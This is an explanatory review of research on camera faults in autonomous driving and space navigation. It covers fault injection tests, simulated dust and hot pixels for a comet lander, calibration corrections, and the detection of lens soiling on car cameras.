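Ceccarelli and Secci first describe the driving program as robust against 200 dead pixels. A few paragraphs later, however, they cite the collisions under the same setting as evidence that even faults with small visual effects change the program's decisions. Both can be true if the number of collisions rose only slightly, but 150 runs are too few to tell such a small effect from chance. The result also has little bearing on the detector test with 500 dead pixels, because the share of dead pixels differs. The simulator's pictures have only about 61,000 pixels, so 200 dead ones are one in 300, roughly three times the share in the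 KITTI pictures.

Neither experiment tested a camera that delivers no images. In the simulation, the fault was present in every frame of a run, so the results don't show how the car would react if a lens cracked halfway through a turn. The six detectors date from 2016 to 2020, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems, many of which combine several cameras with other sensors.

### Training on injected faults

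FastBox was trained on images with random changes in brightness, and it handled brightness faults slightly better than the other single-camera detectors. Ceccarelli and Secci considered this too little evidence to draw a conclusion, but suggested that programs might learn to tolerate camera faults if trained on them.

In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (2023), Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues in the Florence group made altered copies of German, Belgian and Italian collections of traffic sign pictures, using 13 camera faults in 103 settings. They trained three image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) twice on each collection, once on the clean pictures alone and once on the clean and altered pictures together.

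Training on faulty pictures helped with nearly every fault. On the Italian signs, which were the hardest, MobileNetV2's accuracy under the worst dirt setting rose from 74% to 96% after it trained on dirty pictures. MobileNetV2 also improved on clean pictures. The best classifier for the Italian signs went from 46 mistakes in 1,159 clean pictures to 9, and the best one for the German signs went from 82 mistakes in 12,570 to none.

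The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, the altered training set was 104 times as large, and each classifier went through its training set ten times, so those trained on faults had far more training. That alone may explain some of the improvement on clean pictures. Second, the tests used the same stock overlays as the training. A classifier trained on thousands of signs with 36 patterns of dirt may have learned to ignore those patterns, but mud of another shape could still confuse it.

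In one of its own experiments, the group trained MobileNetV2 on clean pictures plus one kind of fault at a time, then tested each version on all 13 faults. For 12 of them, training on the same fault worked best. The exception was condensation, for which training on broken-lens pictures helped most. Training on one fault therefore only partly prepares a model for others, and a fault that nobody thought to include remains a risk.

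Ice, noise and extreme brightness remained difficult. Accuracy under ice fell to 89% on the Italian signs for some settings, because the ice covered much of the sign. Training cannot recover a sign that the picture does not show, and the classifiers in this study always choose one of the sign categories. The training therefore helps them compensate for faults, but they still give no warning when they are wrong. Atif and colleagues planned to add a separate fault detector that would discard pictures too damaged to classify.

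### A model car in the laboratory

Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), from the University of Siegen and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, moved from simulation to a small physical vehicle in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*. They used a 1:10 model car that steers between two lane marks with one camera and a neural network. Their software added blur, rain, a crack, noise and colour fringes, each at a slight, medium and extreme level, to the camera's images before they reached the network.

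The team measured the effect of each fault twice. It first drove the car without faults, recorded the pictures, altered them afterwards and ran the network on both versions. The steering error for a fault of type T and intensity I over n pictures is

Θ = √( Σ (θ_T,I(i) − θ(i))² / n )

where θ(i) is the steering command for picture i without the fault and θ_T,I(i) the command with it. Steering commands range from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The team then let the car drive with the fault and compared its path with the path from a fault-free drive. It divided each set of results by the largest value, so that the worst fault scores 1.

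The two measurements give different results. Slight colour fringes scored 0.99 on the recorded pictures, close to the worst result of all, but 0.17 on the track, the best of all 15 combinations. Part of the gap may exist because a driving car gets a new picture after each steering command and can correct a small mistake, which recorded pictures do not allow.

Measurement error may explain the rest. The team calculated the path from motion sensors whose errors build up quickly, so it could use only about six seconds of driving. Each figure also comes from a single test. Medium noise scored 1.00 on the track and extreme noise only 0.62, which seems unlikely to be a real effect. Khound and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of their method.

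The team also picked the overlay pictures for each level of rain and cracks by intuition. On the recorded pictures, the "slight" crack caused a larger steering error than the "medium" one.

### Searching for the worst fault: FADE

The best evidence on a more modern system comes from *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They tested Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system, which combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Their tool, FADE, has 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Seven of the camera faults are damage to the camera itself, and the other nine come from outside, such as mud or strong light.

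Tian and colleagues describe faults with adjustable formulas. For rain on the lens, the altered pixel is

new value = (1 − L) · old + L · (t · old + (1 − t) · N)

where L is 1 under a streak of water and 0 elsewhere, t is the transparency of the water and N is random noise centred on zero. If t is 0.7 and N happens to be 10, a pixel of 100 under a streak becomes 0.7 · 100 + 0.3 · 10 = 73. The length, angle and transparency of the streaks can all vary, so a program can search for the combination that causes the most trouble.

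FADE searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a few random versions of a fault and runs each one in a simulated traffic scene. It scores a version higher the closer the car comes to a collision and the further the car strays from its fault-free path. It then swaps settings among the best versions and makes small random changes to them, stopping when the same versions stay on top for three rounds. This search found more violations than trying settings at random.

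FADE counts a run as a violation only if the car, with the fault, collides, obstructs other road users, breaks a speed limit, runs a red light or fails to reach its destination, and the same car does none of these things in the same scene without the fault. Tian and colleagues criticise the Florence study for lacking this check, since some of its collisions might have happened anyway. The criticism is fair for individual collisions but weaker for the totals, because Ceccarelli and Secci repeated all their routes with clean pictures. FADE's rule shares a weakness with the Florence rule, because a car that notices a blocked camera and pulls over commits a violation by failing to arrive.

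The next table shows Apollo's results beside those of the Florence study. The columns measure different things, so only the order of the faults can be compared between them.

| Fault | Six detectors on KITTI | Camera-only program in CARLA | Apollo: violations per 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | mostly small losses | among the worst | 34.2 |
| Blur | all at or below 60% at level 10 of 25 | among the worst | 25.0 |
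| Rain on the lens | 21–90%, depending on overlay | in between | 10.2 |
| Ice on the lens | heavy losses with the worst overlays | in between | 2.7 |
| Condensation or mist | heavy losses with the worst overlays | among the worst | 0.2 |

Apollo was hardly affected by mist, ice or dust, or by a camera knocked slightly out of position (0.6 violations). Tian and colleagues attribute this to the lidar, which still measured the distance to obstacles. But a lidar knocked out of position caused 95 violations per 100 scenes, and even the mildest lidar fault caused 51. Apollo tolerates camera faults largely because it relies less on the camera to avoid obstacles.

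This protection does not extend to traffic lights, because lidar cannot detect their colour. Faults in the colour balance caused two silent failures in Apollo: a red tint made it take a green light for red and stop at the junction, and a yellow tint made it take a yellow light for green and drive on.

The violation counts come from a search for the worst case. A figure of 34.2 for a broken lens means that in about a third of the scenes the search found several versions of the crack that led to a violation, not that a third of cracked lenses cause one. The counts also depend on how the tester simulates the fault. When the team used a simpler brightness change from an existing benchmark, violations from too much light fell from 28.1 to 9.6.

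Tian and colleagues then repeated a sample of the violations with a real car running Apollo 6.0. They covered parts of the lens with paper or scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for people and other cars. On average, 60% of the violations from the covered lens and 62% of those from the confetti happened again, compared with about 80% for the lidar faults and 92% for the strong light. The team regards this as support for its simulations, although about four in ten of the camera violations did not recur. The team did not repeat scenes that Apollo had passed in simulation, so the experiment cannot show how many real violations the simulator missed.

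### Labelled faults in timed bursts: the Milan toolkit

The open-source toolkit by Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano builds on both lists of faults. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It sorts faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Software faults include lost data and frames in the wrong order, which the Florence library cannot reproduce because it alters one picture at a time.

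Each routine has four severity levels, and a tester can schedule faults in bursts (unbroken runs of faulty frames). A burst can start and end mid-drive, so a tester can measure how many frames pass before a system detects the fault and whether the system recovers after the burst ends. The Florence experiments could not measure either.

The toolkit also labels every frame with the fault's category, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. Testers can use these labels to count false alarms and calculate detection coverage.

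So far, Possenti and colleagues have published only examples of altered recordings from Boreas, a public collection of camera, lidar and radar data. They have not run a detector on these recordings, so nobody yet knows how much accuracy one would lose at any of the four levels.

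## Simulating dust and broken pixels for a comet lander's camera

Astrone KI is a German concept for a small spacecraft that would hop around comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko and navigate with cameras and laser scanners. Nobody could repair a broken camera there, and commands from Earth would arrive too late to help during a hop, so the software on board would have to deal with bad pictures by itself. To prepare for this, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Airbus listed the faults that such a camera could develop and produced 5,000 computer-generated pictures that contain them (*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, 2025).

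Real pictures with these faults are scarce because few probes have landed on small bodies and mission teams work hard to prevent them with lens hoods, coatings and regular calibration. Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx, which collected samples from asteroids, took huge numbers of pictures, but nobody has found an efficient way to label them pixel by pixel, which is needed to train a program to find faults. Gallon and colleagues found no earlier collection of faulty pictures from space cameras, so they compiled their list of faults from the experience of Airbus's sensor engineers and the calibration reports of past missions.

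### Rendering the comet

The pictures come from a renderer, a program that calculates what a camera would record in a three-dimensional scene. The scene contains the Sun, the spacecraft and the comet, whose shape comes from measurements by the European probe Rosetta. Each picture is 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The spacecraft's position and orientation and the direction of the sunlight vary at random. The team did not model a particular lens or sensor because the mission is at an early stage and has not chosen one.

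Stray light appears only when the Sun is in or near the camera's view, and the team could not have controlled how often that happened if the camera's direction had been purely random. The program therefore points the camera towards the Sun for one group of pictures and away from it for the other. It adds the other faults at random to pictures in both groups, and one picture can have several.

No flight path connects the pictures. This prevents a detector from overfitting to one trajectory, but a detector trained on single pictures cannot use the fact that dirt and broken pixels stay at the same place in the frame while the landscape moves.

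### Grains of dust as dips in brightness

Dirt on a lens does two things to a picture. It blocks some of the light from the scene, and it scatters light from elsewhere into the camera. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects with a model that comes down to

observed = a × clean + b

Here a is the fraction of light that the dirt lets through, from 0 (blocked) to 1 (clean), and b is the scattered light. Both differ from pixel to pixel, and b also depends on the total light falling on the lens, including light from outside the picture. With a = 0.8 and b = 10, a pixel of 100 becomes 90 and a pixel of 20 becomes 26, so the same dirt can darken bright ground and brighten dark ground.

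Gu and colleagues checked the model by projecting a shifting checkerboard onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so anything the camera recorded there was scattered light. The difference between the brightest and darkest values at each pixel gave the share of light that got through. The sum of the two parts differed by only 0.6% from a photograph of the fully lit scene.

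The comet pictures use a simpler version. Each grain is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped dip in brightness:

dip(x, y) = P · exp(−½ · (x²/σ₁ + y²/σ₂))

P is the depth of the dip at the centre, between 100 and 200 on a scale of 255, and x and y are the distances from the centre. The spreads σ₁ and σ₂ are between 3 and 6. With P = 150 and both spreads at 4, the dip is 150 at the centre, 91 two steps away and 20 four steps away. Each dusty picture gets 30 to 100 grains, which the team chose to make the darkening noticeable and give a detector enough examples.

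This leaves out b, the scattered light. A dip in brightness doesn't show against a black sky, but a real sunlit grain can glow there and look like a star. The omission matters most when the camera faces the Sun and sunlight falls directly on the lens. Collections of pictures taken through real dirt are rare outside space research too. Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, note that most machine-learning programs for cleaning up such pictures have relied on synthetic examples.

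The size of the spots is also doubtful. Willson, Maimone and colleagues, in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*, worked out what dust does to the cameras of NASA's Mars rovers. Each pixel collects its light through a patch of the lens, and a small grain covers only part of that patch. The grain therefore leaves a blurred spot whose width depends on the patch, while the size of the grain decides only how dark the spot is:

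share of light blocked = (diameter of grain / diameter of patch)²

A 0.1 mm grain blocks 2.6% of the light passing through a patch about 0.62 mm wide, and a 0.25 mm grain blocks 16%, but both produce spots of the same width. Willson and colleagues tested this by scattering particles of three sizes on a window in front of a lens. The spots were 90 to 102 pixels wide at the narrowest aperture, where the predicted width was 98, and 191 to 203 pixels wide at the widest, where it was 195.

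In the simulated comet images, each dust grain causes a dip in brightness with its own width and depth. If the spreads are in pixels, the dips are only four to six pixels wide at half depth. A detector trained on these images may look for small, sharp dots of mixed sizes, whereas dust on a real lens would produce broad, faint ones of equal size.

Willson and colleagues used their model to test two programs for the Mars rovers. The first estimated a lander's sideways speed from three pictures taken during the descent. A dust spot could spoil the estimate because it stays in place while the ground moves. The program compared its four results with one another and with the motion sensors. If they disagreed, it returned "NULL", a flagged response. After 100 simulated descents, the team judged the program robust enough against one or two grains of dust.

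The second program measured distances with two cameras. In 3,780 tests with up to 2,000 tiny grains, it lost at most 3% of its measurements. The tests counted only how many pixels still got a distance, so they could have missed wrong distances. Dust later settled on both rovers' cameras on Mars without noticeably affecting the distance measurements.

Hayabusa2's cameras degraded much more. Kouyama, Tatsumi and colleagues (2021) report in *Post-arrival calibration of Hayabusa2's optical navigation cameras (ONCs)* that one wide-angle camera lost about 60% of its sensitivity after the first touchdown on the asteroid Ryugu. The likely cause is fine material that the thrusters and the sampling projectile threw up. A nearby telescopic camera with a long hood lost only about 15%. Separate dark grains poorly reproduce a film of dust that dims the whole image.

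Dust is a particular concern for a craft that has to fly again after every landing. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity avoided the problem by using only its motion sensors during take-off and landing, but a film of dust left on the lens would affect the entire next hop.

### Dead and hot pixels

Unlike a dead pixel, a hot pixel still responds to light, but it adds a false signal. Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, gives its output as

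value = gain × (light × t + leak × t + offset)

until the pixel reaches its maximum. Here t is the exposure time, and the gain, which photographers know as the ISO setting, is the amplification of the signal. The leak is a small current that flows even in the dark, and some hot pixels also have a fixed offset. Take a hot pixel in complete darkness with a leak of 200 per second, an offset of 3 and a gain of 1. After a hundredth of a second it reads 5, which is easy to overlook. After half a second it reads 103, and with the gain doubled it reads 206.

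Most hot pixels come from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that damage the sensor's crystal. Glenn Chapman's group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, where Meneses wrote his thesis, has followed more than 30 cameras over about 15 years. To find defects, the researchers cover the sensor and take pictures at exposures from 1/125 of a second to 4 seconds. A healthy pixel stays near zero, apart from noise, while a hot pixel's value rises in a straight line as the exposure gets longer. The software accepts a pixel as hot only if the line's slope or offset is more than three times its margin of error. In thousands of tests, the group found no truly stuck pixels, whose value never changes. Pixels that looked stuck were hot pixels with a very strong leak or a large offset.

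Hot pixels accumulate at a nearly constant rate over a camera's life, according to Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers*. The rate depends on the size of the pixels and on the gain. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*, extended the measurements to phone cameras, whose pixels are much smaller. The formula in Meneses's thesis is

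D = 10^(−1.12) × S^(−3.15) × ISO^0.522

where D is the number of new hot pixels per year on each square millimetre and S is the pixel width in micrometres. For 4-micrometre pixels at ISO 3200, D is about 0.065, or 23 new hot pixels a year on a sensor of 360 mm². Halving the pixel width multiplies D by almost nine. The gain is in the formula mainly because stronger amplification brings out weak defects that would otherwise disappear in the noise.

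The formula is only a rough guide. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, estimate that such a sensor may collect 128 hot pixels in 3.2 years at ISO 3200, whereas the formula gives about five and a half years for the same number. The formula also describes cameras on Earth, where the atmosphere and magnetic field block much of the radiation. Nobody has established the rate for a sensor on a comet.

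The demosaicing method determines how far the error from a broken pixel spreads. In the simplest method, each missing colour value is the average of the nearest cells that measured that colour. Suppose a broken red cell reads 200 on a black background. The four cells beside it then get a red value of 100, and the four at its corners get 50. The false signal covers nine pixels and adds up to 800, four times the original. Green cells lie closer together, so a green defect of 200 spreads only to the four cells beside it, which get 50 each.

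More elaborate methods can make this worse. One that Meneses tested spread a single defect over 36 pixels, and saving the picture as a JPEG with medium compression spread it over 256. Two defects close together do even more damage, but Chapman and colleagues calculated in 2019 that with 128 hot pixels on a 20-megapixel sensor, the chance of two falling in the same 5×5-pixel square is only 4%.

Gallon and colleagues imitate a hot pixel with a small cross, the defect and the four pixels beside it. This shape fits a defect in a green cell better than one in a red or blue cell. They set the brightness at random instead of calculating it from an exposure time. Each faulty picture gets 10 to 150 broken pixels, or at most about one in 7,000. As with the dust, they chose the number to give a detector enough to learn from, so it does not predict how many pixels will break during the mission.

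The team also adds lines to some pictures. A CCD, an older type of sensor, shifts charges step by step towards the readout, and the team gives hot pixels in these pictures a faint trail in that direction. Faulty readout electronics can turn a whole row or column black or white, and the team adds one to five such lines. The Cassini and OSIRIS-REx missions both reported many broken pixels that caused no critical problem, but on OSIRIS-REx more than three close together could make the software misdetect objects on the asteroid's surface.

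### Stray light, label masks and a first detector

The last three faults are stray light, vignetting and degraded optics. Stray light is flare and glare from light that bounces between the lenses. To simulate it, the team pastes one to ten ready-made rings, discs and polygons along the line from the Sun through the centre of the picture. This old computer graphics method looks less realistic than simulating the lens, but it does not depend on a particular lens. Vignetting is the darkening towards the edges that every lens produces. The light falls off with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the centre, so about half is left at the edge of this camera's view, 32.5° out. For degraded optics, the team blurs the whole picture.

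The renderer produces label masks with each picture that show which pixels are faulty. Dust, broken pixels and stray light have separate masks, so a developer can train a detector for one fault or for all of them. The dust mask is the dust pattern that the program applied. To make the stray-light mask, the program renders the scene again without flares and subtracts the second picture from the first. Vignetting and blur affect the whole picture, so a mask would be of little use, and the detector study below uses a yes-or-no label for them instead.

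Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues trained a detector on these masks in *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors* (2026). They first tried all three kinds of masked fault together, then concentrated on stray light, for which large public collections of pictures exist. Their network is small enough for a spacecraft's limited computers, and they trained it first on 7,962 ordinary pictures with artificial flares and then on 800 of the comet pictures.

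Before the second stage, only 26% of the pixels that the network marked in comet pictures were really stray light, and it found 40% of the affected pixels. One reason was that it kept marking the Sun itself as a flare. After the second stage, which trained it on comet pictures, the figures rose to 91% and 96%.

The team also counted whole flares, because missing a flare is more dangerous than outlining it badly. At first the detector seemed to find only 31% of them, but the masks were faulty. Where a broken line crossed a flare, the program had labelled those pixels as broken, which cut the flare's mask into pieces, and each piece without a match counted as a miss. After the team smoothed the masks to close the gaps, the share rose to 99%. However, this count is lenient about poor outlines, and the network scored 77% on it even before it was trained on any comet pictures.

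In the planned system, the navigation software would compensate for faults by ignoring the marked pixels and feeding the rest into a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the craft's position from its motion sensors and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If a flare goes unmarked, the software could mistake it for a landmark or a star and calculate a wrong position. A false alarm does less harm because it only removes some good pixels, and the filter can run on its predictions for a while. The software should reject a picture if too much of it is faulty, but the team has not yet worked out the threshold.

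The test pictures come from the same renderer and use the same set of flare shapes as the training pictures, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would work with a real camera. The poor results before the second stage show how much a detector's performance can drop when the pictures change. Gallon and colleagues say the next step is to test on real mission pictures.

### Corrections that cause errors of their own

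Mission teams have long corrected camera faults without machine learning. One method uses a defect map, which lists the positions of broken pixels, and software replaces each listed pixel with the median of its neighbours. If the neighbours read 98, 100, 101 and 102 and the broken pixel is stuck at 255, the new value is 100.5, halfway between the two middle readings. The median also works when one of the neighbours is defective. If the neighbour reading 102 were instead a hot pixel at 255, the median would still be 100.5, while the average would be 138.5. In a colour camera, the software must do this before demosaicing and use neighbours of the same colour.

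A distant star may fill just one pixel, and if that pixel is mapped as broken, the star disappears from the picture. Software that has no map and replaces every pixel that stands out does more harm. It changes a star of 255 among neighbours of 10, 11, 12 and 13 to 11.5, and does the same to every other star of that size. The picture then looks clean but has no stars to navigate by, and there is no warning of the failure.

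A defect map also goes out of date as new hot pixels appear, and unmapped ones can be mistaken for stars. Even a new map may be incomplete if the camera's settings change. The hot pixel that read 5 after a hundredth of a second might not appear on a map made at that exposure, although it reads 103 after half a second.

A probe without a lens cap can photograph dark sky to update its map of defective pixels. The Hayabusa2 team did this at several sensor temperatures, according to *Updated Inflight Calibration of Hayabusa2's Optical Navigation Camera (ONC) for Scientific Observations* (2018). These pictures also contain stars, which can't be distinguished from hot pixels in a single frame. If the spacecraft turns between frames, the stars move across the image while the hot pixels stay in place.

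Flat-field correction deals with uneven brightness, including the shadows of dust. It needs a dark frame, taken without light, and a flat frame, taken of an evenly lit surface:

corrected = (raw − dark) / (flat − dark)

Suppose the dark value is 10 everywhere. A clean pixel that reads 110 in the raw picture and 210 in the flat frame is corrected to 100/200 = 0.5. A pixel under a grain that blocks a fifth of the light reads 90 and 170, and is corrected to 80/160 = 0.5 as well, so the grain's shadow disappears. Software usually multiplies the results by a constant to restore the normal brightness scale.

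If the grain then falls off, the pixel reads 110 again, but the software still divides by 160 and gets 0.63, which leaves a spot 25% too bright where the lens is now clean. A new grain on the clean pixel would give 80/200 = 0.4, a dark spot that could be mistaken for a small crater. Such changes happen in space. In September 2020, Hayabusa2's telescopic camera took a picture of its built-in lamp that had dark patches about 5% below normal, and by December the patches had disappeared. A flat frame from September would have put bright patches into the December pictures.

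A flat frame can also erase real features if the surface it was taken from was uneven. On a comet, the ground may be the only large bright surface available. If a white rock reads 160 in both the raw picture and the flat frame, its corrected value is (160 − 10)/(160 − 10) = 1. Ordinary ground that reads 110 in both also gets a value of 1, so the rock can't be distinguished from the ground in the corrected picture. For Hayabusa2's wide-angle cameras, the team used an evenly lit panel before launch and stars afterwards, turning the spacecraft so that the starlight fell on different parts of the sensor.

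After Hayabusa2's first touchdown, the old flat frames would have made Ryugu look less than half as bright as it was. Kouyama and colleagues updated the calibration, and the cameras kept their scientific value. A craft that hops would need to check its flat frames after every landing, which it could do with a lamp like Hayabusa2's. But even a new flat frame mainly corrects for the light that the dust blocks. A frame taken by lamplight cannot remove the light that the dust scatters, because that light changes with the direction of the Sun.

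## Recognising dirt on a car's camera lenses

A car can wash its camera lenses, and a program that recognises dirt can start the wash. The car supplier Valeo works on such programs for its surround-view systems, which use four wide-angle cameras on the outside of a car for parking and slow traffic. The main front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, but the surround-view cameras are exposed to mud and water splashed up by the tyres. Valeo's programs have to find the dirt itself, whereas the Florence experiments measured how well detectors work despite it.

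### Real dirt, outlined by hand

For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 pictures from car cameras. According to *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), the team put a random pattern of dirt on a lens, had a driver take the car out for a while, then repeated this with a new pattern. The dirt was mostly mud, dust, water and detergent foam.

SoilingNet uses every tenth frame of its videos. Annotators drew a rough polygon around each dirty area and marked it as opaque if nobody could tell what was behind it, or transparent if the colours of the scene still came through, however blurred. Because the label depends on visibility rather than the substance, a thick splash of water can be opaque.

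*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a public collection of fisheye road pictures, and Valeo released 5,000 labelled pictures as part of it. The four label classes are clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. Transparent and semi-transparent differ in whether a person can still recognise objects through the blur, and annotators often disagree about that.

Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving*, scored a dirt-detecting network by intersection over union, the overlap between the area the network marked and the labelled area, divided by the total area the two cover together. The network scored 81% for opaque dirt, 50% for semi-transparent dirt and 36% for transparent dirt. The team then trained a second system to redraw the outlines and asked three reviewers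 to compare them with the human-drawn ones. On average, the reviewers preferred the machine's outlines in 43% of pictures and the human ones in 15%, and found the rest about equal. Poor labels therefore explain part of the low score for transparent dirt.

### One network for driving and for dirt

The computer in a car has little spare capacity. SoilingNet was designed for a chip that performs about a trillion operations per second and already runs object detection and scene segmentation. Networks for these tasks have an encoder, which turns the picture into a compact set of features such as edges and textures, and a smaller decoder, which turns the features into an answer. SoilingNet uses a single encoder for all three tasks and adds a small decoder for dirt. In one comparison, the shared network detected dirt almost as well as a separate one, finding 55% of it rather than 56%, with the same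 false positive rate of 14%.

Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) took more care to protect the driving tasks in *TiledSoilingNet*. They first trained the encoder on detection and segmentation, then froze it and trained only the dirt decoder. The dirt pictures had no labels for cars or roads, and the team expected joint training to disturb detection and segmentation, which were more important.

Sharing an encoder has a safety drawback because if the encoder crashes or receives a corrupted picture, the dirt detector fails along with the functions it is supposed to monitor.

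### Scores from 2019 and 2020

The decoder divides each picture into tiles and classifies each one, so the rest of the software can locate the dirt. In *SoilingNet*, with tiles of 64 × 64 pixels, the network found at least 99% of the soiled tiles on each of the four cameras, but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled. More than half of the pictures in the collection showed dirt, so a larger share of the flags would be false on ordinary roads, where most pictures are clean.

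The paper reports that, when classifying whole pictures, the network trained on all four cameras flagged 21 of 29,354 clean pictures as soiled and missed 25 of 34,688 soiled ones. These scores probably include pictures on which the network had trained, because the test set had only 15,291 pictures and the number of clean pictures scored equals the clean training and test pictures combined.

A network trained only on the front and rear cameras flagged 30% of clean pictures as dirty when tested on all four cameras. The same training had produced almost no false alarms on the front and rear cameras alone, so nearly all of these must have come from the side cameras, where about 60% of clean pictures would have been flagged. A carmaker that moves a camera to a new position should therefore expect to collect new pictures.

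Das and colleagues divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and used a network to classify each tile. Their confusion matrix, which compares the network's predictions with the labels, covers about 62,500 soiled tiles, of which the network classified 512 as clean. If the driving software cannot use any soiled tile, detection coverage is 99.2%. The network also flagged about 11,200 of 124,800 clean tiles as soiled, a false alarm rate of 9.0%. It was much worse at identifying the type of dirt, and classified only 58% of the tiles with transparent dirt correctly.

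### What newer detectors reach

The public WoodScape pictures come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same scene. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that the official split puts frames from the same run in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by remembering scenes. They split the pictures again by scene and checked the labels by hand, finding 685 pictures with obvious errors, 519 with unclear labels and about 1,375 inconsistently labelled as transparent or semi-transparent. If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half the collection.

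On the new division, the best of nine standard segmentation networks classified 94.0% of pixels correctly, and a larger encoder raised this to 94.5%. Beránek and colleagues compare this with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet and conclude that labelling pixels works better than labelling tiles. The comparison is weak because they had only the public pictures and wrongly took the older figure to refer to tiles of 4 × 4 pixels. The 87.4% is the share of large tiles, sixteen to a picture, that TiledSoilingNet classified correctly. Its results cover about 187,000 tiles, which would fill only three pictures if each tile were 4 × 4 pixels.

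The best evidence from outside WoodScape comes from commercial trucks in China. In *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on WoodScape and tested it on 50,458 frames from hundreds of these trucks. People had sorted the frames into five levels of severity. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with these levels, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. This is probably a little optimistic, because the team adjusted the weights in the score after seeing results on the truck pictures. The correlation was 0.72 before the adjustment.

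A much simpler method can work if it targets fewer kinds of fault. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that looks for only two signs of a fault: a covering that wipes out the texture of the picture, and an abrupt change in brightness. The monitor raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, although that is still consistent with a true rate of one every three hours. It detected 67% of the faults it was designed for and 1.6% of the others.

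### Painting dirt onto clean pictures

Soiling a lens by hand and outlining the result is slow, and the team never gets a clean version of the same view. For *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues built a program that paints dirt onto clean pictures. It uses CycleGAN, a method that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without needing matched pairs. The simpler of their two versions works in four steps:

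1. CycleGAN produces a small, dirty version of a clean picture.
2. A second network marks where the dirt is, and the program blurs the edges of this mask, because the edges of real dirt let some light through.
3. A third network enlarges the dirty picture and the mask to full size.
4. The program lays the dirty picture over the clean one with the same weighted average that the Florence library uses for its overlays, and the mask sets the opacity of each pixel.

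Blending is needed because CycleGAN changes the whole picture, and the background should stay as it was. The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to outline the dirt. The other version, DirtyGAN, generates new dirt shapes by mixing those of real patches.

Non-experts could not tell the painted dirt from real dirt. The team then trained a detector on different sets of pictures and tested each version on 2,000 pictures of real dirt.

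| Training pictures | Score on real dirt |
|---|---|
| 8,000 painted | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
| 8,000 real, plus flipped and altered copies to make 16,000 | 78.2% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 painted | 91.7% |

A detector trained only on painted dirt was poor at finding real dirt. Adding painted pictures to real ones helped far more than adding ordinary copies. The size of the gain is less certain, because the painting program had learned from the dirt in WoodScape, so the detector may have benefited from seeing more of the same patterns.

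Yang and colleagues got a different result when they tested on other vehicles. They painted dirt with Stable Diffusion, a newer image generator, and added up to 1,260 of the pictures to their training set. The error on WoodScape hardly changed, but the rank correlation on the truck pictures fell from 0.79 to 0.71. In some painted pictures, areas labelled transparent looked almost opaque, so the network learned a wrong scale.

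In *CLP*, Park, Choi and colleagues put real mud, water drops or condensation on glass plates and photographed 300 scenes through them with a phone. The plate either touched the lens or sat 1, 3 or 5 cm in front of it. The gap made a large difference for mud. The best segmentation network scored 57% through a clean plate at every distance, but with mud it scored 36% when the plate touched the lens and 23% at 5 cm. A program that paints dirt onto images but ignores the gap between the lens and its cover will miss this effect.

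### When to start the wash

The system Valeo describes sprays warm water, which also melts ice, and some versions blow the lens dry. Each false alarm wastes water from a tank that someone has to refill. Older detectors gave each tile of the image the class that seemed to fill the largest part of it, and the car washed the lens if most tiles were not clean. Das and colleagues give the example of a tile that is 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque, which counts as clean although more than half of it is dirty. If all sixteen tiles looked like this, the car would not wash the lens, even though 53% of it was dirty. It would wash a lens with nine tiles 51% covered and seven spotless, which is only 29% dirty. The network Das and colleagues built therefore estimates the area of each kind of dirt in a tile, and a carmaker can set a threshold on the total.

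The next table shows the trade-off in setting such a threshold, using the 9% false alarm rate per tile from TiledSoilingNet. The table assumes that errors in different tiles are independent.

| Flagged tiles needed to start a wash | Clean pictures that would start one | Largest fully covered area that would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 78% | none |
| 3 of 16 | 17% | 1/8 of the picture |
| 5 of 16 | 1.1% | 1/4 |
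| 9 of 16 | almost none | 1/2 |

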